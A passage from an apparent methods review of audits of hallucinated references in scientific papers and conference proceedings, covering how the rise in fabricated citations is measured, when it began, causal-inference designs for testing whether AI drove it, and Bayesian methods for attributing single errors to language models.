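The teams also define a false reference differently. Zhao and colleagues count a reference as unmatched if its title differs too much from any real one, even if a person could work out which paper the author meant. Topaz and colleagues tried to screen such cases out, though their screening model may also have discarded some fabricated references. But the students' hand check suggests that badly garbled titles make up only a small part of the excess, so the difference in definition probably matters less than the missing PMIDs.

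Someone could test this by running a title search on the 28.5 million references that the *Lancet* audit excluded. Until then, 4,046 is best read as a minimum, and the two audits do not contradict each other.

A third estimate falls between them. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes an analysis by *Nature* and the company Grounded AI of about 4,000 publications that five large publishers released in 2025. Grounded AI's software ranked the publications by risk, and journalists checked the 100 most suspicious. They found that 65 contained a reference to a work that did not seem to exist and 22 had only sound references. The other 13 remained unclear.

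That makes at least 1.6% of the publications, compared with 0.2% of 2025 papers in the *Lancet* audit. The *Nature* sample covers all subjects and includes references without PMIDs, so its figure should be higher. Naddaf and Quill extrapolate the 1.6% to more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications from 2025. They had no sample from an earlier year, so their data can't show whether the rate rose.

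### Computing conferences

Xu and colleagues have the longest baseline among the conference audits. From 2020 to 2024, an average of 0.89% of papers contained an invalid reference. In 2025, about 235 of 14,607 papers (1.61%) did, compared with about 130 expected at the earlier rate. The excess of about 105 papers is far too large to be chance. The mix of conferences hardly changed either. NeurIPS, which had the most invalid references, supplied 37% of the papers in 2024 and 36% in 2025.

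The yearly figures combine two kinds of error. Of the 739 invalid references, Xu and colleagues could trace 136 to real works with badly wrong details and classed the other 603 as ghosts. They do not report the two kinds separately by year, so the number of ghosts could have risen by more or less than the total. They state that the timing alone does not establish AI as the cause.

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found a much steeper rise at three conferences on language processing. The researchers used software to flag references that mentioned one of these conferences or arXiv but had no close match in the databases. They then checked the flagged references in each paper until they found a false one. They counted a reference as false if no such work existed, or if the closest work differed in at least two key details, such as the title and the authors.

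| Conference | Main submission period | Papers | Papers with a false reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAACL 2024 | December 2023 | 1,561 | 2 (0.1%) |
| ACL 2024 | February 2024 | 2,721 | 7 (0.3%) |
| EMNLP 2024 | June 2024 | 2,954 | 11 (0.4%) |
| NAACL 2025 | Late 2024 | 1,929 | 35 (1.8%) |
| ACL 2025 | February 2025 | 4,510 | 86 (1.9%) |
| EMNLP 2025 | May 2025 | 4,167 | 154 (3.7%) |

Reference lists stayed about the same length, so longer lists cannot explain the rise. The software flagged references in 14.3% of papers in 2024 and 18.1% in 2025, an increase of about a quarter, but the share of papers with a false reference confirmed by hand rose ninefold, from 0.28% to 2.59%. The share of papers in which every flag was wrong also grew, from 14.0% to 15.5%, which accounts for more than a third of the increase in flagged papers.

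Sakai and colleagues did not check any year before 2024, reasoning that false references were already negligible at NAACL 2024. The 2024 papers they checked are an imperfect baseline, because many of the people who wrote them already had ChatGPT. The researchers also warn that a false reference does not prove that the citing author used AI. One paper cites a nonexistent 2024 work on "distraction-based attack prompts" by Chen, Kumar and Yang that has an entry in Google Scholar, so an author could have copied the reference from there.

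Russinovich and colleagues report the highest figures. They class two or more references as likely hallucinated in about one in 20 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025, which would be around 285 papers. Xu and colleagues found only 68 papers with two or more invalid references over six years at eight conferences, including NeurIPS and USENIX Security.

False author lists probably account for part of the gap, because Russinovich and colleagues count them and Xu and colleagues ignore them if the title is real. For example, Denny and colleagues found a reference with a real title and venue but entirely false authors. False positives may account for some of the rest. The figure of one in 20 can therefore mislead if quoted without its definition. Russinovich and colleagues also found increases after ChatGPT's release in several of the conferences they studied.

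### When the rise began

ChatGPT had been available for more than a year before most of these series turned sharply upward.

| Audit | Interval | Clearest upturn |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Month | Mid-2024 |
| Topaz and colleagues | Quarter | Mid-2024 |
| Sakai and colleagues | Conference | Papers submitted between mid-2024 and late 2024 |
| Xu and colleagues | Year | 2025 |
| Denny and colleagues | Year | 2025 |

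These dates agree better than they seem to. Conference papers usually appear several months after submission, so authors had written many of the 2024 papers before the middle of that year. A change in mid-2024 would show up mainly in the 2025 proceedings. Zhao and colleagues give two dates for the start of the sharp rise in the unmatched rate, 2023 in one place and mid-2024 in another.

Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay to publication lag. CIDRAP reports their argument that because models became widely available in late 2022 and 2023, papers written with them would reach PubMed Central from mid-2024. The dates do not quite fit, because counting back 100 to 200 days from July 2024 gives December 2023 to March 2024, a year or more after ChatGPT's release. Time spent writing would account for some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

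Preprints are a better test because authors can post them without waiting for a journal. If publication lag had caused the delay, the excess should have appeared on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN three to seven months before it appeared in PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues place the steepest growth at about the same time in all four repositories. The curves rise gradually, so a difference of a few months would be hard to see, but publication lag cannot explain why the excess took a year and a half to appear in preprints.

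Zhao and colleagues suggest that ghost references increased when changes in the tools led people to ask AI for sources. Researchers were already using chatbots to polish their prose in early 2023, but a chatbot that only edits sentences has few chances to invent a reference. Later products could search the web and assemble a reading list.

The difficulty is that search ought to make invented references rarer. The rate of hallucinated references in papers is roughly

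*a* × *h*

where *a* is the share of references that authors take from a model without checking and *h* is the share of those that the model invented. Estimates of *h* vary widely. Naddaf and Quill cite an experiment in which GPT-4o invented nearly 20% of 176 references in reviews of mental-health research. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that the newer model invented 7.1% of 2,736 references on orthopaedic guidelines. Xu and colleagues classed 51% of GPT-5's references as invalid in their own test and found that switching on web search had no consistent effect across 13 models, though they reached the models through an outside service that may not have activated the full search tools. Specialised academic search tools almost never invent references, according to Tay.

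To produce the arXiv excess of 0.39%, authors need to have taken only 0.8% of their references unchecked from a model if models invent half of the references they supply, or 5.6% if models invent 7%. So if better tools lowered the invented share, *h*, from 50% to 7%, the unchecked share, *a*, must have grown sevenfold to keep the number of ghosts constant. This is possible, since people may check less when a tool is usually right, but nobody has measured *a* over time. Xu and colleagues asked about it once, and 13 of the 75 researchers in their survey who used AI admitted to citing papers that it suggested without reading them.

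Xu and colleagues instead think that chatbots had little effect on their own series in 2023 and 2024, and that the jump in 2025 came from AI agents, which can write whole sections of a paper with little supervision. Agents may have accelerated the rise in 2025, but they cannot have started it if the monthly and quarterly series turned upward in mid-2024.

The delay weakens the causal argument somewhat. A prediction that ghost references would jump when ChatGPT appeared would have been wrong, and researchers proposed both the lag and the search tools as explanations after seeing the data. Another cause that began in 2024 would fit the dates equally well, but it would have to have affected physicists, biologists, social scientists and computer scientists within about a year of each other, in preprints as well as reviewed papers. Paper mills or changes to a single index could hardly have done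 all of that.

### Errors that never reach the record

All these audits depend on which papers get past editors and moderators. Zhao and colleagues also obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected. By August 2025, the rate of hallucinated references in rejected manuscripts was 2.2%, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Still, an estimated 78.8% of references to nonexistent works passed moderation, because arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects. In 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that journals later published, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the journal versions.

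Journals may catch more fake references by rejecting whole manuscripts. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references, using checks she had not run before 2025. Grounded AI's co-founder said the company's software flags about ten times as many problematic references in submissions as in published work.

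Stricter screening makes published papers look better than submitted manuscripts. If more editors adopt such checks, the rate of ghost references in journals could level off or fall even if authors still submit as many as before. An auditor could measure the difference by running the same checker on submissions and published papers from the same months.

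## Research designs that test whether AI caused the rise

The before-and-after audits all found that ghost references became more common, mostly from mid-2024. Retraction Watch reports that Topaz and colleagues noted that the sharpest increase they found came at about the same time as the rise of AI writing tools. Timing alone is weak evidence that AI caused the increase, because any other change in those months would fit equally well, and the errors may already have been rising.

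An existing trend can make a before-and-after comparison misleading. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) compares the number of posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, before and after ChatGPT's release and attributes the decline to ChatGPT. But posting had already fallen from about 110,000 posts a week in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, according to *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024). A before-and-after comparison around almost any date in that period would have found a decline.

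### Interrupted time series

An *interrupted time series* allows for the existing trend. The analyst fits a line to the data from before an event and measures how far the later data depart from it:

*y*ₜ = *β*₀ + *β*₁*t* + *β*₂*D*ₜ + *β*₃*tD*ₜ + *ε*ₜ

Here *y* is the error rate and *t* is the number of months since the event, negative for earlier months. *D* is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards, and *ε* is random variation. The old trend is *β*₀ + *β*₁*t*. The level change *β*₂ is a sudden jump at the event, and the slope change *β*₃ is extra growth in each later month, so the estimated effect after *t* months is *β*₂ + *β*₃*t*.

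Before ChatGPT's release, weekly posts on Stack Overflow were falling by about 7,000 a year. At that rate, they would have fallen from 60,000 to about 56,500 six months after the release, but they fell to about 40,000. That is 29% below the level the trend predicted, while a simple before-and-after comparison gives a drop of 33%.

The design assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed the error rate at the same time. Ghost references are harder to test this way because their steepest growth began about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Analysts could move the event date to mid-2024, but if they choose the date by looking at the errors, they will find a break there whatever caused it. A better date would come from evidence about AI use, such as when researchers began asking chatbots for sources.

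In a *placebo-date test*, the analyst pretends that the event happened on various earlier dates and fits the same equation to data from before the real event. If many of the false dates produce breaks as large as the real one, the real break is not unusual. Zhao and colleagues' data include 35 months up to November 2022. Keeping at least six months on each side leaves 24 possible placebo dates. If each of the 25 dates, including the real one, were equally likely to show the largest break, the real date would do so 4% of the time. But neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the 24 tests are equivalent to far fewer than 24 independent ones.

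The yearly figures from Xu and colleagues allow a rough version of this test. Between 2020 and 2024, the share of papers with an invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98%, so no two years differed by more than 0.22 percentage points. In 2025 it rose by at least 0.63 points. That rise is unusual, but this test can't show whether AI or something else caused it.

### Difference-in-differences

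A comparison group can control for causes that affect everyone. For example, an auditor could compare the unmatched rate in fields where many authors adopted AI with the rate in fields where few did.

| | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-adoption fields | 0.30% | 0.70% | 0.40 points |
| Low-adoption fields | 0.30% | 0.42% | 0.12 points |
| Difference between the rises | | | 0.28 points |

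The *difference-in-differences* estimate of AI's effect is 0.28 points. If a database became equally worse at matching references in all fields, both rises would grow by the same amount and the estimate would not change.

The estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed equally without AI, which analysts call parallel trends, and if AI had no effect on the low-adoption group. Write *e*₁ and *e*₂ for AI's effects in the high- and low-adoption fields, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ for the changes that would have happened anyway. Then

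estimate = (*e*₁ − *e*₂) + (*b*₁ − *b*₂)

Suppose that 60% of authors in the high-adoption fields and 15% in the low-adoption fields started using AI, and that its effect is proportional to use. The estimate of 0.28 points then reflects a 45-point gap in adoption. The full effect in the high-adoption fields is 0.28 × 60/45, or 0.37 points, so the estimate is a quarter too low. Authors in low-adoption fields might also copy ghost references from papers in other fields, which would shrink the estimate further. AI use in the low-adoption fields and this copying are both examples of *spillover*.

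Unequal trends can bias the estimate in either direction. If high-adoption fields also began to cite more new preprints, and poor indexing of those preprints raised the fields' unmatched rate by 0.10 points, AI's effect would be only 0.18 points. Auditors can check whether the two groups' unmatched rates changed in parallel before ChatGPT, but rates that did so until 2022 may still have diverged later for reasons other than AI.

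### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia after ChatGPT

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow with posts on four similar sites. Two were for programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable, and two were for mathematics, at which the free version was then poor. Six months after ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. The researchers call this a lower bound, because some people on the comparison sites must have used ChatGPT too.

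One study measured the quality of posts by readers' votes and found little change. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) summarises another comparison, between questions about the programming languages Python and R. After ChatGPT's release, there were fewer questions about Python relative to R, and their average score rose. This may not mean that people asked more carefully, because if programmers took their simplest questions to ChatGPT, the remaining ones would score higher on average.

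*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) measured page views, visitors, edits and editors on Wikipedia in twelve languages, six of them spoken mainly in countries without official access to ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's release, views and visitor numbers rose, and edits and editor numbers did not fall. Views and visitor numbers rose less in the languages with access, so ChatGPT may have slowed Wikipedia's growth. A simple before-and-after comparison would not have shown this.

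Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, compared articles within the English Wikipedia. They had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each of 2,206 recently created articles, then split the articles by how closely the two versions matched. Among articles up to six months old, those that GPT-3.5 imitated closely lost about 29,000 monthly views relative to the others. The evidence for a drop in edits was weak.

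However, views of the articles that GPT-3.5 imitated well hardly changed. The estimate comes almost entirely from a rise in views of the articles it imitated badly, so it depends on the assumption that views of both groups would have risen without ChatGPT. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, and the second group probably included more articles about later events. Interest in those events could have raised views even without ChatGPT.

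None of these studies measured factual accuracy or references. They show that the design can work with online records, but an audit of errors needs its own outcome measure and check for parallel trends.

### Italy's 2023 block

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from around 1 April to late April 2023. The block was a natural experiment because it changed access to AI for some people and not others, for reasons unrelated to the quality of anyone's work.

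Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared over 8,000 professional users of the code-hosting site GitHub in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after Italy blocked ChatGPT. They measured output by whether a user published a new software release on a given day, which happened only 2.4% of the time. Their broader measures of activity showed no clear change.

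A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a larger study of more than 36,000 users that added Spain to the comparison group and used different outcomes. In this version, less experienced Italian users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the block. Project owners also accepted a larger share of these users' proposed code changes, which was the study's measure of quality. Experienced users' overall output did not change, though they did slightly less routine work. The same researchers, studying the same event, found a loss in one version and a gain for some users in the other, depending on the sample and the outcome. An auditor should therefore choose both before looking at the results.

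The block was also incomplete. Italians could get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), and other AI tools remained available, including GitHub's coding assistant. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a stronger version of the design, which compares Italy with France and Portugal before, during and after the block. An effect of the block should appear when it begins and fade when it ends, and few other causes would produce that pattern.

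Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023 is of little use for studying fabricated references, because it lasted only about four weeks and researchers take months to write a paper. Topaz and colleagues found only about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers that year, so even 10,000 Italian papers would have been too few to show a fall.

With longer bans, such as those in Russia and China, a comparison based on official access could mistake the high-adoption group for the low-adoption one. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy which reports that scientists use ChatGPT more in countries that prohibit it.

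A change in publishing rules could provide a better test. According to Tay, arXiv now threatens a one-year submission ban for authors who clearly failed to check AI-generated content, including hallucinated references. An auditor could compare how often ghost references appear on arXiv and bioRxiv before and after the announcement. A relative fall on arXiv would show that the threat worked, but not that AI had made the references, because checking also removes human mistakes. If careless authors moved from arXiv to bioRxiv, the comparison would exaggerate the threat's effect.

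### Dose-response

If AI causes ghost references, they should be most common where authors use AI most, a pattern called a *dose-response* relationship. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern across arXiv's subfields, where the correlation between AI-styled prose and the estimated rate of hallucinated references was 0.441. Squaring the correlation gives 0.19, so AI-styled prose accounts for about a fifth of the variation in that rate between subfields. They also found that individual papers with stronger signs of AI writing had more hallucinated references.

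A common cause could produce the same pattern. Authors in a hurry may be more likely both to use a chatbot and to paste in references without checking them. Suppose hurried authors write 3,000 of 10,000 papers and use AI for 80% of them, while other authors use AI for 40% of theirs. Suppose also that ghost references appear in 3% of hurried authors' papers and 1% of the others, and that using AI changes neither rate.

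| | Papers | With a ghost reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI used | 5,200 | 100 | 1.9% |
| AI not used | 4,800 | 60 | 1.3% |

Papers written with AI appear about 1.5 times as likely to contain a ghost reference, although AI caused none of them.

The correlation across subfields is harder to explain by haste. Both of its measures are changes from the period before ChatGPT, so a subfield that was always hurried would not score higher on either for that reason. Haste would have to have grown most in the subfields where AI use grew most. The paper-level result could still reflect longstanding differences in haste, because a single paper has no earlier period to compare it with.

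Authors may well have started working more hastily. From the years before 2023 to 2025, the output of arXiv authors who cited hallucinated references grew 1.9 times as much as that of similar authors. On SSRN, it grew 3.1 times as much. If chatbots made this faster pace possible, the extra errors are part of AI's total effect, even if the authors introduced them by hand.

Following the same authors over time controls for any carelessness that stays constant. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* compares authors before and after their first AI-styled paper. The comparison group is authors with no such paper, each randomly assigned a placebo start date between January 2023 and June 2024. The study measures how loosely each cited work is connected to the rest of the reference list. An auditor could use the same design but count ghost references instead. The design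 would still fail to isolate the effect of AI if authors tended to start using it when a deadline or a job search made them hurry.

The user study by Xu and colleagues does not show whether using AI led participants to insert more invalid citations. The paper says that participants who used AI inserted them at a significantly higher rate, but the study was an anonymous questionnaire about habits and opinions, and none of its 40 questions measured how many invalid citations anyone had inserted.

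### Negative controls

A *negative control* is an outcome that the rival causes should affect but AI should not. If it rises as steeply as ghost references do, a rival cause is probably responsible for both.

Wrong page numbers and DOIs are unsuitable as controls because AI makes these errors too, even though people were making them long before ChatGPT. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search the titles and authors of 931 papers and asked for complete references. Only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. Page numbers were right 77.5% of the time and DOIs 75.5%, but for papers from 2025 and 2026, page numbers were right only 41.4% of the time. Spelling mistakes are also unsuitable, because chatbots correct them.

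A better control is the rate at which a checker fails to find real works. Gaps in an index and badly extracted text cause these failures, and AI should have little effect on either. In Sakai and colleagues' audit of language-processing conferences, the share of papers whose flagged references all turned out to be real grew by about a tenth between 2024 and 2025, while the share with a confirmed false reference rose ninefold. If checking problems had inflated both shares by a tenth, a rise of more than eightfold would remain.

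This control tests for faulty checking, not for careless authors. A control for carelessness would have to be a mistake that AI neither adds nor removes, and few such mistakes remain now that most authors use AI for editing. An auditor could instead use papers that journals received before ChatGPT's release but published afterwards, since many journals print both dates. ChatGPT cannot have supplied the references in their original manuscripts, and these papers went through the same databases as newer submissions published in the same month. But authors may have added references during revision, and few such papers were still being published when the steep rise began.

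### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

No list of rival causes is ever complete. A *sensitivity analysis* asks how strong an unknown cause would need to be to explain the result without AI. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed a simple measure in 2017, the E-value. If errors are *R* times as common in one group as in another, then

*E* = *R* + √(*R*(*R* − 1))

To explain a rise over time, the hidden cause would have to be at least *E* times as common in the later papers and multiply the risk of an error by at least *E*. If one factor is smaller than *E*, the other has to be larger.

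In the audit by Topaz and colleagues, the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose about tenfold, so *E* is about 20. If paper mills were the hidden cause and had already produced 5% of papers in 2023, they would have to have produced every paper in early 2026 and been 20 times as likely as other authors to include a fabricated reference. Growth in the number of paper-mill manuscripts therefore cannot explain the whole rise unless they were very rare in 2023. Mills could explain more of it if they changed how they made their references, and using a language model is one obvious way to do that.

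The rise that Xu and colleagues found, from 0.89% to 1.61% of papers, is much easier to explain without AI. Here *R* is 1.8 and *E* is about 3. A factor that tripled the risk of an invalid reference could account for the whole rise if it affected a third of the earlier papers and all of those from 2025. The 1.5-fold gap in the example about hurried authors has an *E* of only about 2.5.

The E-value covers hidden causes that make papers worse, but it doesn't cover changes in how auditors count, such as PubMed's software attaching identifiers to more ghost references.

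A similar calculation works for the correlation across subfields. A hidden cause would fully account for it if its correlations with AI use and with hallucinated references multiplied to 0.441. For example, both correlations could be 0.66, or one could be 0.5 and the other 0.88. Growing pressure to publish might be that strongly correlated with both, but a hidden cause with weak correlations could not fully account for the result.

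### Whether models invent enough references

AI can have caused a measured excess only if authors take enough references from it. To find out how many, an auditor can divide the excess by the share of references that models invent. If models invent 20%, the excess of 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues found in PubMed Central requires

0.27% / 20% = 1.35%

of all references to come unchecked from a model.

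That seems plausible. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, about 15% of all respondents, not just those who used AI, had cited papers suggested by AI without reading them. If only 15% of authors take references from AI unchecked, those authors would need to take about 9% of their references that way, or four or five in a list of 50. The survey covered computing researchers, though, and biomedical authors may behave differently.

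The 20% is an assumption. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4% without web search. For the five models released in 2026, the combined rate was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it answered only about half of the requests, so about 20% of the references it gave were fabricated.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models without search and found reference fabrication rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are probably somewhat too high, since 8 of 75 references classed as fabricated turned up in a web search. The overstatement was larger in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of orthodontic advice from five models, where treating references as fabricated when their database lookup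 had failed raised the rate from 74.2% to 89.8%.

Naser also asked the models the same questions without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 answers included any. This fits the idea that editing with a chatbot adds few ghost references.

Search usually lowers the rate of fabricated references, but how much depends on the tool and the request. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* reports no fabricated references from any tool in lists of up to ten on cardiology topics. When the researchers asked for longer lists, 17% of ChatGPT-5's references were fabricated, all of them after the eleventh in a list. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* reports fabricated references from every AI tool tested except OpenEvidence, a medical search tool.

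In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, OpenEvidence also invented none of its 47 references. ChatGPT-4o invented 5 of its 33 (15%), but 21 of the 33 were mentions of guidelines too vague to check. Of the 12 that could be checked, it invented 5 (42%).

For several of these rates, the table shows the share of references that authors would have to use without checking to produce the excess in PubMed Central (0.27%) or SSRN (1.91%). The last row, from *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, counts invented web addresses, which are only a rough substitute for invented papers.

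| Tool | Share invented | Needed for PubMed Central | Needed for SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no search | 45.3% | 0.6% | 4.2% |
| Five models from 2026, no search | 35.3% | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| ChatGPT-5, long lists | 17% | 1.6% | 11% |
| ChatGPT-5, default settings | 7.1% | 3.8% | 27% |
| Eight models with search, web addresses | 4.8% | 5.6% | 40% |

Both excess rates are for August 2025, so the 2026 models cannot have contributed to them, and ChatGPT-5 had only just been released. The rows for these models show how much unchecked copying it would take to keep the excess at the same level with newer tools.

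All the PubMed Central figures are plausible, but the last two SSRN figures are plausible only if at least a quarter of all references come from a chatbot and are not checked. If AI caused the whole SSRN excess, many SSRN authors were probably using models that did not search the web.

This calculation would have ruled out AI if explaining the rise had required authors to take an implausible number of unchecked references from it. The number was plausible, so AI is enough to explain the rise, but other explanations remain possible.

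If models invent 20% of the references they supply, each invented reference in a paper should come with about four real ones that the author also took from the model. Zhao and colleagues looked for traces of these by comparing the real references in papers that had unmatched ones with the reference lists of similar papers. The papers with unmatched references tended to draw their real ones from the work of more productive and more highly cited researchers. This fits Naser's finding that the real papers language models suggest tend to be highly cited.

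This is consistent with AI having supplied part of these lists. But these papers were written by people who had published little before 2023, and newcomers may prefer to cite famous names whether or not they use AI. Repeating the comparison with inexperienced authors from before ChatGPT would show how much of that preference comes from inexperience.

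## Deciding whether AI produced a particular error

Even if AI caused most of the rise in ghost references, an auditor does not know which ones it produced. Suppose a collection has 69 unmatched references and the old rate would have given 30. The excess is 39, but the auditor cannot tell from subtraction which references make up that excess.

Zhao and colleagues therefore give every unmatched reference from the same period the same probability of being AI-made, using the formula from their hand check:

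*p* = *e* / (*e* + *u*)

With arXiv's excess *e* of 0.39% and the illustrative baseline *u* of 0.30%, *p* is 0.57, little better than a coin toss for a single reference. In an earlier month with an excess of 0.03%, *p* would be 0.09.

The probability also depends on what people have already checked. Most of the baseline probably consists of real works that the software failed to find. Once someone confirms that a work does not exist, the main alternative to AI is a ghost reference made by a person. The students' hand check suggested that such ghosts make up at most about 0.07% of references in this example. That would raise *p* to at least 0.39/(0.39 + 0.07), or 85%.

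The figure is lower for the computing conferences that Xu and colleagues audited. The share of papers with a confirmed invalid reference rose from 0.89% to 1.61%, so the increase accounts for only 45% of the affected papers from 2025. Xu and colleagues also counted references to real works as invalid if the titles were badly wrong, which may partly explain their relatively high baseline.

### Updating on a telling feature

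Some references have features that seem to give AI away, such as an author called "Firstname Lastname". Bayes' rule shows how far a feature should change the probability:

*p*′ / (1 − *p*′) = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (*a* / *h*)

where *p*′ is the new probability, *a* is the share of AI-made references with the feature, and *h* is the share of other unmatched references with it. The ratio *a*/*h* is the *likelihood ratio*. In the arXiv example, the starting odds are 0.39/0.30 = 1.3. If half of AI-made references have the feature and 5% of the others do, the odds become 13 and the probability rises from 57% to 93%. If half of both groups have it, the probability stays at 57%, however strange the feature looks.

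An auditor can estimate both shares without knowing who made any particular reference. Unmatched references from before ChatGPT provide *h*. If *f* is the share of recent unmatched references with the feature, then

*a* = [*f* − (1 − *p*)*h*] / *p*

With *h* = 5%, *f* = 30% and *p* = 0.57, *a* is about 49%. This assumes that human errors have kept the same features over time.

To decide whether a model or a person made an error, an auditor has to compare AI errors with human errors, but published comparisons mostly use a different control group. Zhao and colleagues found that authors named in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely to match a real researcher's profile than those named in references to real papers. A 2023 study of ChatGPT found web links in 18% of its fabricated references and 5% of its real ones, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial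 LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. Naser trained a classifier that ranks a fabricated reference as more suspicious than a real one about 88% of the time, mainly because fabricated references list fewer authors. Both the ChatGPT study and Naser's compare a model's fabricated references with its correct ones.

### One hundred references from NeurIPS

GPTZero, which sells a reference checker, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025. Its report, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues), lists 100 false references from 53 papers. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted these references into five categories and gave each one a main code and a second code.

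| Category | Main code | Second code |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication: no overlap with any real work | 66 | 1 |
| Partial corruption: a mixture of real and false details | 27 | 3 |
| Identifier hijacking: a valid identifier that belongs to another paper | 4 | 29 |
| Placeholder: template text that nobody filled in | 2 | 4 |
| Semantic hallucination: a plausible title for a work that does not exist | 1 | 63 |

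Ansari's coding procedure assigned two codes to every reference, so all 100 references were certain to combine at least two kinds of failure. Ansari presents this result as a critical finding. Ansari was also the only coder, and the categories overlap, since a totally fabricated reference usually has a plausible title too.

The study's main limitation for attribution is that GPTZero had already classified all 100 references as AI-made, and Ansari coded no human errors for comparison. Ansari coded 33 of the 100 as having a hijacked identifier. If 3% of human errors also have one, the likelihood ratio is 11, but if 33% do, the ratio is 1 and the feature is worthless as evidence. The study has no data for estimating the human rate.

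GPTZero had also selected the references partly by looking for errors that it considers common in AI output and rare in human writing, such as combining details from several real sources or changing the list of authors. Human errors can have these features too. The nonexistent Salton overview, for example, has a title close to a real one and page numbers taken from another source. GPTZero also counts dropped authors as a sign of AI, although its own example of an ordinary flawed citation is missing an author.

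GPTZero's report does not compare its results with an earlier year. It found false references in 1.1% of papers, not far above the 0.89% that Xu and colleagues found at computing conferences from 2020 to 2024. The two audits used different definitions, so the similar rates do not show that people made most of the 100 false references GPTZero reported. Running the same tool on NeurIPS papers from 2021, with reviewers who did not know the year, would show how often people make errors that GPTZero would attribute to AI.

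One correction also casts doubt on the 66 "total fabrications". It concerns a reference to "Mineclip: Multimodal neural exploration of clip latents for automatic video annotation", with Mehdi Azabou as first author. Ansari describes the reference as a total fabrication with a hijacked identifier. The citing paper's authors told GPTZero that they had meant "Mine your own view", a real paper whose first author is also Azabou. An investigator who does not know which paper the authors meant can therefore mistake a distorted reference for a complete invention. This weakens Ansari's conclusion that models usually invent references instead of corrupting real ones.

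### How much each feature is worth

**Several wrong details.** Denny and colleagues report that most of the references they classified as hallucinated had more than one clue. But an investigator cannot simply multiply the likelihood ratios for each clue, because one mistake can produce several clues. One NeurIPS paper attributes "DeepFM", a real paper on recommendation systems, to Kingma and Ba at a 2015 conference. The authors, date and conference belong to another real paper. A person could make this error by copying that paper's entry as a template and replacing only the title. Suppose a wrong author, date and venue each had a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying them would give 27, but if they always went wrong together, the correct figure would still be 3.

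An auditor can check whether the wrong details all come from one other record, as they could after a single copying slip. One NeurIPS reference has authors who mostly match one paper, the title of a second and the arXiv number of a third. A single slip cannot explain that combination, so a model is a more likely source.

Eight of GPTZero's 100 references contain dummy names or unfinished numbers, such as "Author Song and AnotherAuthor Zhang" or an arXiv number ending in "XXXX". People also write stand-in references and forget to complete them, as the van der Geer example shows. The surrounding details can be more informative than the placeholder. One reference by "John Smith and Jane Doe" has a volume, a page range and a nonexistent DOI ending in 1234, details that a person leaving a note to fill in later would have little reason to invent.

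When the identifier in a citation belongs to an unrelated paper, the investigator should check whether the cited work exists. A mistyped digit can easily turn a real work's arXiv number into another paper's, but a typing error is a much less likely explanation if the work does not exist. The investigator should also check that the identifier was in the author's manuscript, because publishers' software sometimes adds identifiers by matching references automatically.

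**Clusters within one paper.** One NeurIPS paper contains 13 of the 100 false references, and three others contain 15 between them. Independent human mistakes would hardly ever cluster like this. If such mistakes produced ghost references at a rate of 0.07%, only about one in 1,700 lists of 50 references would contain two or more. A cluster is therefore good evidence of a common cause, but that cause could be a language model, older paper-mill software or deliberate fabrication.

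The reverse inference, from few false references to little AI use, is weaker. Ansari suggests that the 49 papers with only one or two false references reflect minimal AI use. But if a model invents 7% of its references, as one test of ChatGPT-5 found, an author who takes 30 references from it without checking will get about two false ones. When a paper has one or two false references, most of its list could therefore still have come from a chatbot.

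### Whether models repeat their inventions

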